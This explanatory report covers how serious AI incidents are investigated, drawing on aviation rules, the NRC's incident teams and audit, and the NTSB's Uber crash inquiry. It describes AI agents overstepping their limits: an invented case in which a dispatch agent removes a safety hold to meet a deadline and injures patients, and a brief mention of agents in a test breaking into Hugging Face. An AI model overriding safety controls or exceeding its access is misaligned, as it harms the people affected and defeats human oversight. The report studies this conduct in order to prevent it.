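# Investigating serious AI incidents: teams, findings and the separation from enforcement

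## What a safety investigation is and the choices that shape it

A safety investigation examines an accident or near-accident to prevent a repeat, not to assign guilt or liability. The practice is most developed in aviation, where Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation (Uniting Aviation, *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage.

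A serious AI incident raises the questions of who investigates it and what the findings may be used for. OpenAI faced these questions in July 2026, when AI agents in one of its own tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two questions depend on each other. An engineer may give a guarded account, or none, if she expects it to reach a prosecutor. But if prosecutors can never see her account, a victim who learns this may reasonably wonder whom the investigation serves.

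### Five activities after one incident

In an invented case, a medicines wholesaler puts an AI agent in charge of dispatch at its cold store. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps with little human direction. A sensor detects that a batch of insulin has become too warm, and the warehouse software places a hold on it. The agent, which has been told to clear the backlog of orders by morning, removes the hold, and the batch goes out to eleven hospitals. At ten, a pharmacist notices that the temperature strip on the carton has changed colour and sends the batch back. At the eleventh, the strip has fallen off, and three patients who receive the weakened insulin end up in intensive care.

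*Incident response* stops the harm. The wholesaler cuts off the agent's access and recalls the batch, while the hospital treats its patients. In its guidance on computer security incidents, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a life cycle of detecting, responding and recovering, with the lessons used for general improvement.

*Incident reporting* means telling an authority about an incident. The wholesaler's first report may be a few lines long and mistaken about the cause. A duty to report an event does not always include a duty to report what an inquiry later finds. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of an AI system must investigate after a serious incident, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the Act, found no specific requirement to report the result.

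*An audit* checks practice against a standard. Suppose the standard requires two people to approve any change to the warehouse software. The wholesaler may pass, because the agent changed a record and not the software, and the auditor's task ends there.

*Enforcement* is action by an authority to punish or compel. The measures in the AI Act include fines, demands for corrective action, and orders to withdraw a system, recall it or restrict access to it.

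*The safety investigation* has to explain why the agent was able to remove the hold, why ten hospitals caught the error and one did not, and what would prevent a repeat. In its rules, the National Transportation Safety Board (2021), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, divides this work into establishing the facts, determining one or more probable causes, and issuing recommendations.

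All of these draw on the same records, and they can interfere with each other. A responder who wipes a server to restore service may destroy evidence an investigator needs. Under the Board's rules, until the Board takes custody of aircraft wreckage, people may move it only to free the injured, protect the wreckage or protect the public, and they must if possible sketch and photograph its original position. The wholesaler could similarly copy the agent's records and settings before shutting it down. NASA, the US space agency, separates the roles by timing. Its interim response team, which secures evidence for later investigators, arrives only once the scene is safe and, according to its training slides, is not an emergency service.

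### Why investigators study near misses

The ten hospitals that returned the insulin had near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but caused none, or far less than they could have. The same warehouse failure injured three patients at the eleventh hospital. Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, reviewed 25 reporting systems outside medicine and argued that the same patterns of causes precede near misses and accidents, and that only the presence or absence of a recovery mechanism determines the outcome. In the insulin case, that mechanism was a coloured strip. A near miss can therefore show both the original failure and what caught it.

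Near misses are also easier to study, since they involve little or no liability and people have less reason to withhold information. Studying them reduces hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was foreseeable once one knows it. They are also more frequent, by 3 to 300 times according to Barach and Small, though that range is too wide to plan with. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, but they apply the argument to AI only on the condition that the proportions are similar. Nobody can check this yet because, according to Sidhu and colleagues, there is no widely adopted system for near-miss surveillance in AI.

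The same researchers point out that the AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has occurred. Under that definition, the ten returned deliveries by themselves would probably not count. Some limit makes practical sense, because a threshold low enough to catch every oddity would overwhelm the people who have to read the reports.

### From facts to recommendations

In the insulin case, investigators would probably find within hours that the agent deleted the hold, because the warehouse log records it. NASA's training material warns that an inquiry that stops at the failed part or person and the immediate cause leaves the underlying causes in place to produce similar mishaps. So the investigators ask why the agent could remove a hold, and find that its account had a supervisor's rights. The IT staff had copied a supervisor's account when they installed the agent, because the wholesaler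 had no procedure for deciding what software may do unsupervised.

The deletion is the immediate, or proximate, cause. The missing procedure is a *root cause*, an organisational condition that would keep causing such events if the wholesaler only replaced the agent. The instruction to clear the backlog by morning is a *contributing factor* because it made the event more likely but was not enough to cause it. The detached strip is also a contributing factor because it made the result worse.

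The term "root cause" can mislead if it suggests that there is exactly one, or that there is a natural point at which to stop asking why. Investigators could go on to ask why the wholesaler had no procedure, but they have to stop somewhere, and a sensible place is a condition that some identifiable body can change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which governs investigations of civil aviation accidents, defines causes broadly as actions, omissions, events, conditions or a combination of them, and adds that identifying a cause does not imply fault.

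An AI agent introduces its own causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts them into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as the tools available to the agent; and cognitive errors, such as misinterpreting a request. It concludes that to tell which factors apply, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. The supervisor's rights would be a contextual factor. If the agent mistook the hold for an outdated record, that would be a cognitive error, and the main evidence would be the transcript, which records the agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results.

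A *finding* is a statement of fact or cause that the investigators consider supported by the evidence, such as "The agent removed the hold at 02:14, using a supervisor's rights." A *recommendation* is a change that they ask a named body to make, such as "The wholesaler should require a pharmacist's approval before any software agent releases a temperature hold." Recommendations are not normally binding, but European aviation law requires the recipient to reply within 90 days, with reasons if it plans no action. The investigating authority then has 60 days to state whether it considers the reply adequate.

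### Eight choices

Investigations differ along eight lines, and European civil aviation offers a worked example of each.

| Choice | What it settles | European civil aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which events start an investigation | Accidents, and incidents with a high probability of an accident; exceptions for some light and unmanned aircraft |
| Convener | Who orders it and controls it | A permanent national authority, independent of the aviation regulators |
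| Team | Who investigates and who only assists | An investigator-in-charge with experts; regulators may advise but take no part in determining causes |
| Powers | What the team can see, seize and compel | Immediate access to the site, wreckage and recorders; power to call witnesses and demand records |
| Deadline | When the answer is due | Twelve months if possible, otherwise a progress statement at each anniversary |
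| Product | What comes out, and who may read it | A public report, with recommendations where appropriate |
| Protection of evidence | How evidence survives, and where it may travel | A duty to preserve records; limits on using witness statements for other purposes |
| Relation to enforcement | Whether punishment waits, runs alongside or uses the results | Separate from court proceedings, which may run at the same time |

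The trigger for an investigation can be a formula or a judgement. Under mishap rules it has since replaced, NASA (2006) set the class of an investigation by the severity of injuries and the direct cost of the damage. A near miss scores low on both, so senior officials could also raise a "high-visibility" event to a higher class. An AI company that relied on cost alone would pass over many events that it could learn from even though they did little damage.

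A permanent body may convene the investigation, or an official may appoint a team for a single event. An appointed team's work depends heavily on its charter, the written order that sets up the team and fixes its scope, questions and deadline. An official who writes the charter can leave his own decisions out of its scope.

Choosing an investigation team is difficult because the people who understand a system best are often those who built it. The National Transportation Safety Board admits companies as "parties" if their products or employees were involved and they can supply qualified technical staff. It bars representatives who hold legal positions or act for claimants or insurers and, where practicable, anyone directly involved in the accident. A company that withholds information can lose its party status. The Board can also issue subpoenas enforceable in federal court, whereas a team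 without such powers depends on what the company agrees to share.

ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, also sets a target of twelve months for the report. That suits aircraft, which fly for decades, but an AI developer may have replaced the model by then. European law reduces the problem by requiring authorities to recommend urgent action at any stage of the investigation, without waiting for the report.

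Evidence can be protected in two ways. An evidence hold requires that equipment, records or data stay unaltered until investigators release them. Protected testimony is testimony that the law keeps, wholly or partly, from courts, regulators or employers. European law reserves witness statements for the safety investigation alone, but a court or other competent authority may order disclosure if the benefit outweighs the damage to the current investigation and future ones.

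### Whether enforcement should wait

The main argument for having enforcement stand back is that people will be more candid. Companies and their employees hold most of the facts, and Wei and Heim observe that voluntary reporting to a regulator fails if fear of fines deters the people meant to report. They argue that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two often call for opposite designs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of AI governance that takes aviation as one of its models, argues that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. A regulator may also have its own failures to hide. Fact-finding without opposing parties can also be faster, because it can skip much of the procedure that a trial or a contested fine requires. Whether protection from enforcement does increase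 reporting is an empirical question, and aviation and health care have the longest experience with it.

One objection to delaying enforcement for a year is that the three patients must wait too, while the wholesaler may go on operating as before. In that time logs expire, employees leave, and a company can settle on its version of events. Barach and Small favour confidential reporting but list "sacrificing accountability for information" among its conflicts. A cooperative arrangement can also lead to capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The firms with the most valuable information are well placed to bargain for leniency.

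Punishment may prevent harm. Wei and Heim report that Kesari (2023) found that laws requiring firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring careless practice. This evidence is indirect because it concerns compulsory reporting, not the timing of penalties. Wei and Heim also describe US carmakers that gave a safety regulator misleading answers and denied defects, in one case before recalling vehicles for the same fault. This could mean that companies need compulsion, or that fear of enforcement makes them less candid.

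Distinguishing separation from delay resolves part of the disagreement. An authority can separate investigators from prosecutors by using different people for each job or by restricting which evidence passes between them, or it can make the prosecutors wait. European aviation law relies on the two forms of separation. Investigators must seek the judicial authorities' agreement before a test that might destroy physical evidence, but they may normally proceed if they don't receive it within two weeks. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has priority over other federal agencies, except where the law provides otherwise for suspected crimes, but those agencies keep their power to investigate.

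People still disagree about how much an inquiry depends on voluntary testimony. Investigators may need little of it to establish what an AI agent did, provided someone has preserved the transcripts and logs, which they can read without promising anyone protection. They are likely to need more testimony to understand the human decisions around the agent. Logs probably won't show why the IT staff copied a supervisor's account or whether someone had warned them against it, and the people who know may lose their jobs for answering.

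## Nuclear incident teams in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants in the United States. It also investigates incidents at these plants and punishes any breach of its rules. In American aviation, the investigating agency is a separate body without enforcement powers. The NRC separates investigation from enforcement within one organisation, mainly through rules on who may join an investigation team and which questions the team must leave to others.

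Most of these rules are in Management Directive 8.3, which the NRC (2023) revised in May 2023. The directive covers any "significant event", meaning an event at a licensed facility that poses an actual or potential hazard to public health and safety, national security, property or the environment. Because it includes potential hazards, it also covers near misses.

### Three levels of response

The smallest response is a *special inspection*, in which one or more technical experts from the NRC's regional office examine the event. An *augmented inspection team* draws on the same regional experts and, according to the NRC procedure *Augmented Inspection Team*, usually adds specialists from headquarters, other regions or outside contractors. An *incident investigation team* is the most formal of the three. It works independently of regional and headquarters managers and reports to the Executive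 Director for Operations, who runs the NRC's staff under the commissioners.

| | Special inspection | Augmented inspection team | Incident investigation team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who serves | One or more regional experts | Regional experts, usually with added specialists | Experts chosen for the event, under a senior manager |
| Past work at the plant | Allowed | Allowed | Not if significant, as far as possible |
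| Who decides to send it | Regional administrator | Regional administrator, after consulting two headquarters directors | Executive Director for Operations |
| Whom it reports to | Regional administrator | Regional administrator | Executive Director for Operations |

The table shows the usual arrangement for power reactors. For some other facilities, a headquarters office leads the inspection and the inspectors report to its director.

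Under the NRC's *Accident Investigation* (2005), an Accident Review Group investigates events of "extraordinary safety significance" and reports to the commissioners themselves. The Executive Director can recommend such a group instead of an incident investigation team or in addition to one. If an event does not justify a team, inspectors follow it up through the baseline programme of routine inspections that every plant receives.

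### How the NRC chooses a team

After an event at a power reactor, inspectors collect the basic facts and the regional staff fill in a screening form. The NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), the manual for this step, lists eight criteria, including operation outside the conditions the plant was designed for, the loss of a safety function, unexpected interactions between systems, and repeated failures of safety equipment. If the event meets any of them, an analyst estimates its risk.

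The estimate is a *conditional core damage probability*, the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged, given the event and the state of the plant at the time. Equipment that was out of service for maintenance counts as unavailable, even if the maintenance was proper. The NRC uses this measure because it reflects how much the event reduced the plant's defence in depth (its successive layers of protection), whether or not the company had done anything wrong.

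An invented case illustrates the calculation. A storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid, and one of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start because of a faulty relay. The same generator failed a test for the same reason a year earlier, so the event meets the criterion for repeated failures. The reactor shuts down as designed, but its fuel still gives off heat and needs cooling. The second generator powers the cooling pumps until grid power returns, and nobody is hurt.

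The analyst asks what else would have had to fail before the core overheated. Suppose that the second generator had a 3% chance of failing too, that a steam-driven pump needing no electricity had a 5% chance of failing, and that the operators had a 2% chance of not restoring power in time. If these failures are independent, the probability of all three is

0.03 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00003,

or 3 in 100,000. A real assessment would add up many such sequences, but each one works in roughly this way.

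The NRC divides the scale into five ranges: below 1 in a million, three ranges that each cover a factor of ten, and above 1 in 1,000. The responses assigned to these ranges overlap, and at 3 in 100,000 the storm could lead to either a special inspection or an augmented team. The regional office has to involve headquarters once the estimate reaches 1 in 100,000. The regional administrator then decides between the two responses, in consultation with the directors of the offices for reactor regulation and for security and incident response. If the estimate had fallen in the range for a special inspection only, the administrator could have decided alone.

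The overlap exists partly because early estimates are uncertain. Suppose mechanics find a relay from the same faulty batch in the second generator. Its chance of failing might have been 30% instead of 3%, which raises the result to 3 in 10,000. The event now falls in the overlap between an augmented team and an incident investigation team, and the Executive Director chooses between them. The manual tells staff to allow for this uncertainty by checking how the assumptions they trust least affect the result.

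Core damage does not necessarily harm the public, because a containment building surrounds the reactor. When an event weakens the containment or could bypass it, the analysts also estimate, if practical, the probability of a large early release of radioactive material. The thresholds for this probability are one-tenth of those for core damage, so a probability of 1 in a million is enough to bring in headquarters.

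The NRC considers sending a team to some other events without any calculation. Its criteria for an incident investigation team include a site area emergency, one of the higher classes of nuclear emergency, and an intrusion into the plant's protected area. They also include a release of radioactive material at more than ten times the applicable limit, and a radiation dose to a worker or member of the public of five times the limit. A much looser criterion covers circumstances "sufficiently complex, unique, or not well enough understood", which lets the NRC send its strongest team to an event that nobody can yet quantify.

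Unlike NASA's older grading by injuries and cost, the NRC's risk estimate can give a near miss a high score. The storm in the example did almost no damage, but it scores fairly high because few layers of protection remained. The method depends on a model of the plant and failure rates for its parts. Where the models are inadequate, the manual tells staff to rely on the listed criteria and their current understanding of the event.

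Managers use the estimate and the criteria to identify which responses to consider, but these alone do not determine the decision. Managers may also take account of openness, public interest and public safety.

### An incident investigation team from charter to follow-up

*The charter.* The head of the responsible NRC office sends the Executive Director a memorandum proposing the team, with a charter attached. The Executive Director must approve the scope. Under the NRC directive, the scope must cover the conditions before the event, the chronology, the response of equipment and people, any earlier warning events, the emergency response, and the event's significance for safety and security. The team must also consider whether the company's and the NRC's actions before and during the event were timely and adequate.

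The Executive Director selects the team. Its leader must be an NRC manager from the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the federal civil service. That rank should make it harder for a regional office to ignore the team. The members are technical experts whose number and fields depend on the event. The NRC picks them, as far as it can, from its rosters of people who have completed formal training in incident investigation.

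Team members should not have been significantly involved in licensing or inspecting the plant, or in other activities that directly affected the event. An inspector who had accepted the company's explanation of the first relay failure would have a reason to play down the second. The rule also excludes inspectors who know the plant, and the regional office partly makes up for this by briefing the team when it arrives and supporting it on site. NRC lawyers also assist the team, and the agency's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, takes part as an observer.

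The team begins its investigation once the plant is safe, secure and stable. If the NRC has activated its own emergency response, the team waits until that response has ended. The people managing the emergency therefore do not have to answer investigators' questions at the same time, but evidence may change during the wait.

*The evidence hold.* The NRC can quarantine equipment and areas to limit such changes. In the storm example, the quarantine list would probably include both generators and their relays. The team leader decides what goes on and comes off the list, and must make sure that the quarantine does not make the plant less safe. The company must still be able to do appropriate maintenance and tests, and to look for the causes of equipment faults. NRC staff monitor its troubleshooting.

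The regional administrator can put these arrangements in writing in a *confirmatory action letter*, which records the company's commitments to keep the plant safe and, where appropriate, not to restart it without the NRC's agreement. The letter may also cover failed equipment, quarantined areas, the preservation of data and the controls on troubleshooting. Troubleshooting can destroy evidence, for example when a mechanic cleans a relay's contacts to see if it works and removes the dirt that stopped it.

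Stenographers from the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel, the NRC body that holds hearings on licences, transcribe the formal interviews. A verbatim record helps investigators compare accounts and reduces later arguments over what a witness said, but it also keeps an operator's unguarded remarks on file. The directive does not bar the NRC's enforcement staff from seeing the transcripts, although it leaves the detailed interview procedure to a separate manual.

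*Interim reports.* The team issues interim reports on its progress, its plans and any important new information. The leader also prepares frequent status reports, flagging safety concerns that may need quick action. If the team found the faulty relays in the first week, the NRC could warn other plants with the same part before the full report was finished.

*The final report.* The team must deliver its report to the commissioners and the Executive Director within 45 days of activation, unless the Executive Director grants more time. ICAO's target for aviation accident reports is twelve months. The team normally briefs the commissioners about a week after delivery, and the NRC usually releases the report publicly the same day. The NRC publishes the report in its NUREG series of technical documents.

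The company and the NRC staff receive the final report for comment after the briefing. The Executive Director can send it to the company earlier, but must place it in the agency's document system at the same time. Because the report is already final, the comments can influence the NRC's next steps but not the team's findings.

Forty-five days is short for laboratory work or a long search through old records, so the leader can recommend further studies to the Executive Director. The directive's example is a study of how NRC staff performed before the event, for cases where the team lacked the time or resources to examine this thoroughly. The provision is sensible, but it also gives a team an acceptable reason to postpone the question its own agency is likely to find most awkward.

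*The follow-up.* After the comments come in, the Executive Director identifies the actions that NRC staff must take, at that plant or more widely. The commissioners approve the actions, and the Executive Director assigns each one to an office. The memorandum assigning them should address every finding, including those that need no action, so that nobody can drop a finding without leaving a record. The lead office documents how it resolved each action, and the Executive Director's system tracks every action separately. The NRC added the requirements to document and track actions when it revised the directive in March 2001 (NRC, 2001).

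An NRC team's findings become tasks for the regulator, which has legal powers over the company, whereas in European aviation the body that receives a recommendation may decline to act. The Executive Director must also check that the staff's actions address the substance of each finding. The weakness is that the Executive Director, who judges whether the agency has done enough, also heads its staff.

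### What an augmented team may leave aside

An augmented team follows many of the same steps. It works from a charter, arranges with the company to preserve evidence, interviews people and looks for causes. Under the NRC procedure, its leader is typically a manager below the senior executive level or a qualified team leader, and is encouraged but not required to have taken a course in leading such inspections. During the initial debriefing, if enough information is available, the leader recommends whether to continue, upgrade to an incident investigation team or scale back to a special inspection.

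People who have inspected or licensed the plant may join an augmented team. They know its layout, staff and history, so they can start faster than outsiders. But they may have to examine an event that their earlier inspections might have prevented. The NRC accepts this risk for events of moderate significance and tries to avoid it for the most serious ones.

An augmented team is not responsible for examining whether the regulatory process contributed to the event. If the process appears to have contributed, the team sends feedback to the office that runs the inspection programme. An incident investigation team, by contrast, must examine the NRC's own conduct. This limit on augmented teams is probably more important than their looser rule on membership.

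The team also leaves others to decide whether other plants have the same problem and to judge the company's longer-term repairs. The NRC reasons that such work could delay the fact-finding and place an unwarranted burden on the company. In the storm example, the team would check that the company had replaced both relays, and later inspectors would judge whether its new purchasing rules were good enough to keep bad relays out.

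### Davis-Besse in 1985 and San Onofre in 2012

On 9 June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main and auxiliary feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor through the steam generators. Several pieces of equipment failed, and an operator trying to start the auxiliary supply pressed the wrong buttons and cut it off. Staff had to leave the control room and restore equipment by hand. They succeeded before the core was damaged, which makes the event a near miss.

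The NRC sent a team from headquarters, and its report appeared the following month. The team found that an underlying cause was the owner's lack of attention to detail in looking after the plant's equipment. Staff had often dealt with faults superficially, without finding out why they occurred. An inquiry that stopped at the operator's mistake would have missed this and left the equipment in the same condition.

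In January 2012 a tube leaked in one of the nearly new steam generators at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California, and the operators shut the reactor down. After several tubes failed pressure tests in March, the NRC sent an augmented inspection team. The team reported in July that tubes had vibrated and worn against one another because the manufacturer, Mitsubishi, had used a computer model that underestimated the flow conditions inside the generators.

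The team left ten items for later inspection. The owner, Southern California Edison, announced in June 2013 that it would close the plant permanently. Later that year the NRC cited the company for failing to check the design adequately, and rated the finding as low to moderate in safety significance. The public had the technical explanation more than a year before the agency decided whether there had been a violation.

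### How the NRC separates fact-finding from enforcement

The NRC directive bars an incident investigation team from specifically assessing violations of the agency's rules and from deciding whether the plant may restart. In the storm example, the team could find that the company had replaced the first relay without asking why it failed, but other NRC staff would decide whether this broke a regulation and could then begin enforcement. Enforcement after a special or augmented inspection also goes through the agency's normal organisation and procedures.

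One reason for this division is speed. To establish a violation, officials have to match the facts to the wording of a rule and judge how serious the breach was, and the company may dispute both. The augmented-team procedure warns inspectors not to let such judgements substantially delay the report. The division also keeps investigators from looking only for broken rules, since a bad batch of relays could cause an accident even if the company complied with every rule.

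An idle plant earns nothing, so the company may want to restart it before the team has reported. If so, the regional administrator and the relevant office director consider whether restart is acceptable, and the Executive Director has to agree. The team leader briefs them on the facts the team has found, but the team has no vote.

The NRC separates investigation from enforcement mainly by using different people for each. Its directive neither prevents enforcement staff from using a team's report nor requires them to wait for it. The separation is even looser for augmented teams, which may document inspection findings as long as this does not interfere with the charter or cause substantial delay. Their leader may also discuss apparent violations with the company at the closing meeting.

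The NRC's Office of Investigations can run its own inquiry into suspected wrongdoing in parallel with the safety investigation. If it learns that the event was significantly more serious than people had thought, it must tell the regional and headquarters offices. Under the 2023 edition of the NRC screening manual, inspectors who suspect intentional wrongdoing while evaluating an event must in turn tell their managers and submit an allegation form, naming themselves as the people raising the concern.

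A maintenance worker at the plant might therefore be slow to admit that he had signed off a relay test he never did. The NRC does not have to rely on goodwill, because a plant needs an NRC licence to operate and a company that wants to restart has a strong reason to hand over records and make its staff available. This pressure probably works better for documents and equipment than for the worker's account, since his interests and the company's may differ.

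The separation is also weaker at the top of the agency. The Executive Director selects the investigation team, directs it on policy and technical matters, and must ensure its independence. The same official then identifies the follow-up actions and has to agree to the restart. An outsider could reasonably doubt that such a team would blame the NRC's leadership for an accident. The Inspector General's presence as an observer and prompt publication offer some protection, but the team is still part of the NRC.

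### The 2023 audit and later changes

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Processes for Deploying Reactive Inspection* (May 2023) examined how consistently the agency decided which events deserved a team. The auditors found 112 properly filed evaluations of events at power reactors between January 2018 and July 2022. Ten of these led to special inspections, and none led to an augmented team or an incident investigation team. They also found 28 misfiled evaluations, three of which had led to special inspections.

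About 9% of the 140 evaluations led to a team of any type. In more than four years, none led to the one type that must examine the NRC's own conduct. The NRC rarely uses the upper levels of its system, but the events may have been minor, so these figures alone do not show that it should have sent more teams.

The audit was more critical of the records behind the decisions. Of the 112 forms, 55 did not adequately justify all the relevant "no" answers, and 48 gave too little information about the technical specifications (the detailed safety limits and conditions in a plant's licence). A reviewer could not easily tell from such a form whether staff had been right to send nobody. A decision not to investigate produces no investigation report, so the form may be the only explanation of that decision.

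Regional staff told the auditors that the screening questions were too broad and subjective. Several staff found terms such as "loss of safety function", "major deficiency" and "repeat failures" confusing. Two of the four regions had their own lists of events that normally needed no evaluation. The auditors concluded that regions could reach different answers about similar events, but they did not show a particular case where this had happened.

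The auditors also found that the NRC had last updated the screening manual in 2011 and the directive in 2014. The 2014 directive carried an expiry date of June 2019 (NRC, 2014). The agency was supposed to assess periodically whether the guidance worked, but had not done so. Two of the three managers responsible for these assessments did not know that the directive required them.

The NRC withheld all but one of the 140 forms from the public. NRC managers told the auditors that publishing the forms would not improve public understanding of nuclear safety, and might cause unnecessary fear when the agency decided against an inspection because the risk was low. The NRC Office of the Inspector General replied that the forms recorded decisions the agency had already made and often contained nothing sensitive. The public usually already knew about the incident from the company's own report to the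 NRC. The auditors have the better case on this point, because people who know that an incident occurred but not why the NRC chose not to inspect have more reason to be suspicious.

The audit recommended completing the forms and making them public where possible, defining the screening process more clearly, with examples, and periodically checking whether the guidance was effective. The agency said it generally agreed and made no formal comments. In December 2023 it reissued the screening manual. The NRC's *Change Notice 23-036* (2023) describes the new edition as carrying out the first two recommendations, and adds a seven-day limit for completing an evaluation. The NRC now publishes forms without sensitive content when it publishes the related inspection report.

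The new edition only partly addressed the criticism. It gave all regions a common list of events that generally need no evaluation, such as an uncomplicated reactor shutdown or a loss of cooling that operators quickly reversed. But it kept much of the wording that had confused the staff, including "major deficiency" and "loss of a safety function". It refers readers to the agency's document database for examples of completed evaluations.

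The NRC's *Volume 8*, its catalogue of such directives, still lists the May 2023 edition of the directive as active. According to the manual's table of contents, which the NRC (2026) updated in August 2026, the agency reissued the screening manual in May 2025, so some of the December 2023 criteria may have changed. It has not reissued the procedures for special and augmented inspections since June 2022.

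A larger change affects the NRC's baseline programme of routine inspections. In the March memorandum *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved a revision to make the programme more efficient. A month earlier, Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) had reported that the staff's proposal could cut the hours of direct inspection at US plants by 38%. Most of the events in the audit led to no team, and the NRC follows up such events through the baseline programme. Under the NRC's *Follow-up of Events and Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2025), inspectors do this work as events require, so the cut would not necessarily reduce it directly. But inspectors who spend fewer routine hours at a plant may know less about it when something goes wrong.

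## Two self-driving car crashes: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, and dragged her along the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has no power to regulate or fine anyone, investigated the Uber crash. It issued no report on the Cruise crash. Regulators and prosecutors acted against Cruise, and the fullest public account of the crash came from a law firm that Cruise and General Motors had hired.

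### How the NTSB investigates

Other agencies regulate the industries that the NTSB investigates. The Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules for aircraft, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets and enforces safety standards for cars. The NTSB can only make recommendations to these agencies. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because, as Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* explains, regulators may themselves become part of an investigation.

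Five members head the agency. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and each serves a five-year term. According to guidance from the NTSB (2024), they take turns accompanying the "go-team" that travels to a major accident, and they later vote on the probable cause and the recommendations.

The NTSB learned of the Tempe crash the next day and sent specialists in vehicles and highways, company operations, human performance and onboard recorders. In a large investigation, NTSB specialists lead groups that each cover one subject. The groups also include experts from the parties, which are the companies and agencies that the NTSB admits to the investigation. At Tempe the parties were Volvo, which made the car; Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which ran the tests; and the Arizona Department of Transportation.

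The NTSB's *The Party System* presents this arrangement as a way for a staff of about 400 to handle well over a thousand aviation cases a year, as well as cases in other kinds of transport. In the Uber investigation, the arrangement was also useful because the company had built its own driving software, and outsiders would have struggled to interpret the data without its engineers.

Depending on the company's engineers is risky, and the NTSB limits the risk in several ways. The experts report to the NTSB during the investigation, and the company cannot send lawyers. Representatives also certify to the NTSB that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation, although they may later use in court the facts they learn. At Tempe, investigators compared the speed and movement data from Uber's system with data from Volvo's recorders and found that the two matched. They could not do the same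 for Uber's record of what its software had detected, because Volvo's driver-assistance systems were off.

Each group's chairman writes a factual report. The parties check it for accuracy, and the NTSB places it in a public file called the docket. The Tempe docket includes the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one group's 16-page factual report on the self-driving system.

The parties do not take part in the analysis or help write the final report. A party may propose its own findings, probable cause and recommendations, but these also go into the docket, where anyone can compare them with the NTSB's. The board members then debate the draft at a public meeting, where the parties may not address them. Other government agencies also have no part in determining the cause, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *NTSB Board Issues Final Rules*.

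The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a target of 12 to 24 months for an investigation. Afterwards, staff keep in contact with the organisations that received recommendations and track whether they adopt them.

### What courts and companies may use

Federal law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of civil suits. The U.S. Code's *Title 49* bars the use of any part of a Board report in a suit for damages over a matter mentioned in the report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014) applies this bar to the report that contains the Board's determinations, such as the probable cause. Courts may still admit the factual reports, including those of the group chairmen. FindLaw's *Definitions* shows the same wording in place in January 2025.

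After a crash like the one in Tempe, a family suing the company could show a jury the group's timeline of what the sensors detected, but not the NTSB's conclusion that the company had managed risk badly. The family would need its own expert to argue that point. An NTSB investigator could not serve as that expert, because Board employees may testify only about facts they gathered. In civil suits they testify through depositions or written answers, never in court. The rule is meant to preserve the Board's impartiality and keep it from having too much influence on lawsuits. It also saves investigators from spending time as witnesses.

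This protection has limits. A company that cooperates helps assemble a factual record that its opponents can use against it. The bar applies to civil suits for damages, with no mention of criminal trials, and it does not stop a regulator from acting on the report. Under a separate provision, a court may release unpublished cockpit and vehicle recordings to the parties in a lawsuit only if a fair trial requires it. International aviation rules add their own protections.

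The Code of Federal Regulations also allows parties to share information from the investigation within their own organisations to prevent another accident or repair a fault, but they may not give it to outsiders before the NTSB releases it. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published information about the crash without approval. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. A company that loses party status can no longer take part in the fact-finding, but the NTSB can still subpoena its records.

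### The last six seconds at Tempe

Shortly before ten at night, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo controlled by Uber's software approached at about 45 mph. One employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct what happened.

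The software used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and assigned most classes a likely goal. For example, the likely goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. The software then used the goal and the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

This method had three weaknesses that mattered at Tempe. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It treated any object classed as "other" as stationary. Its list of goals did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

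| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the lane to the left | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
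| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
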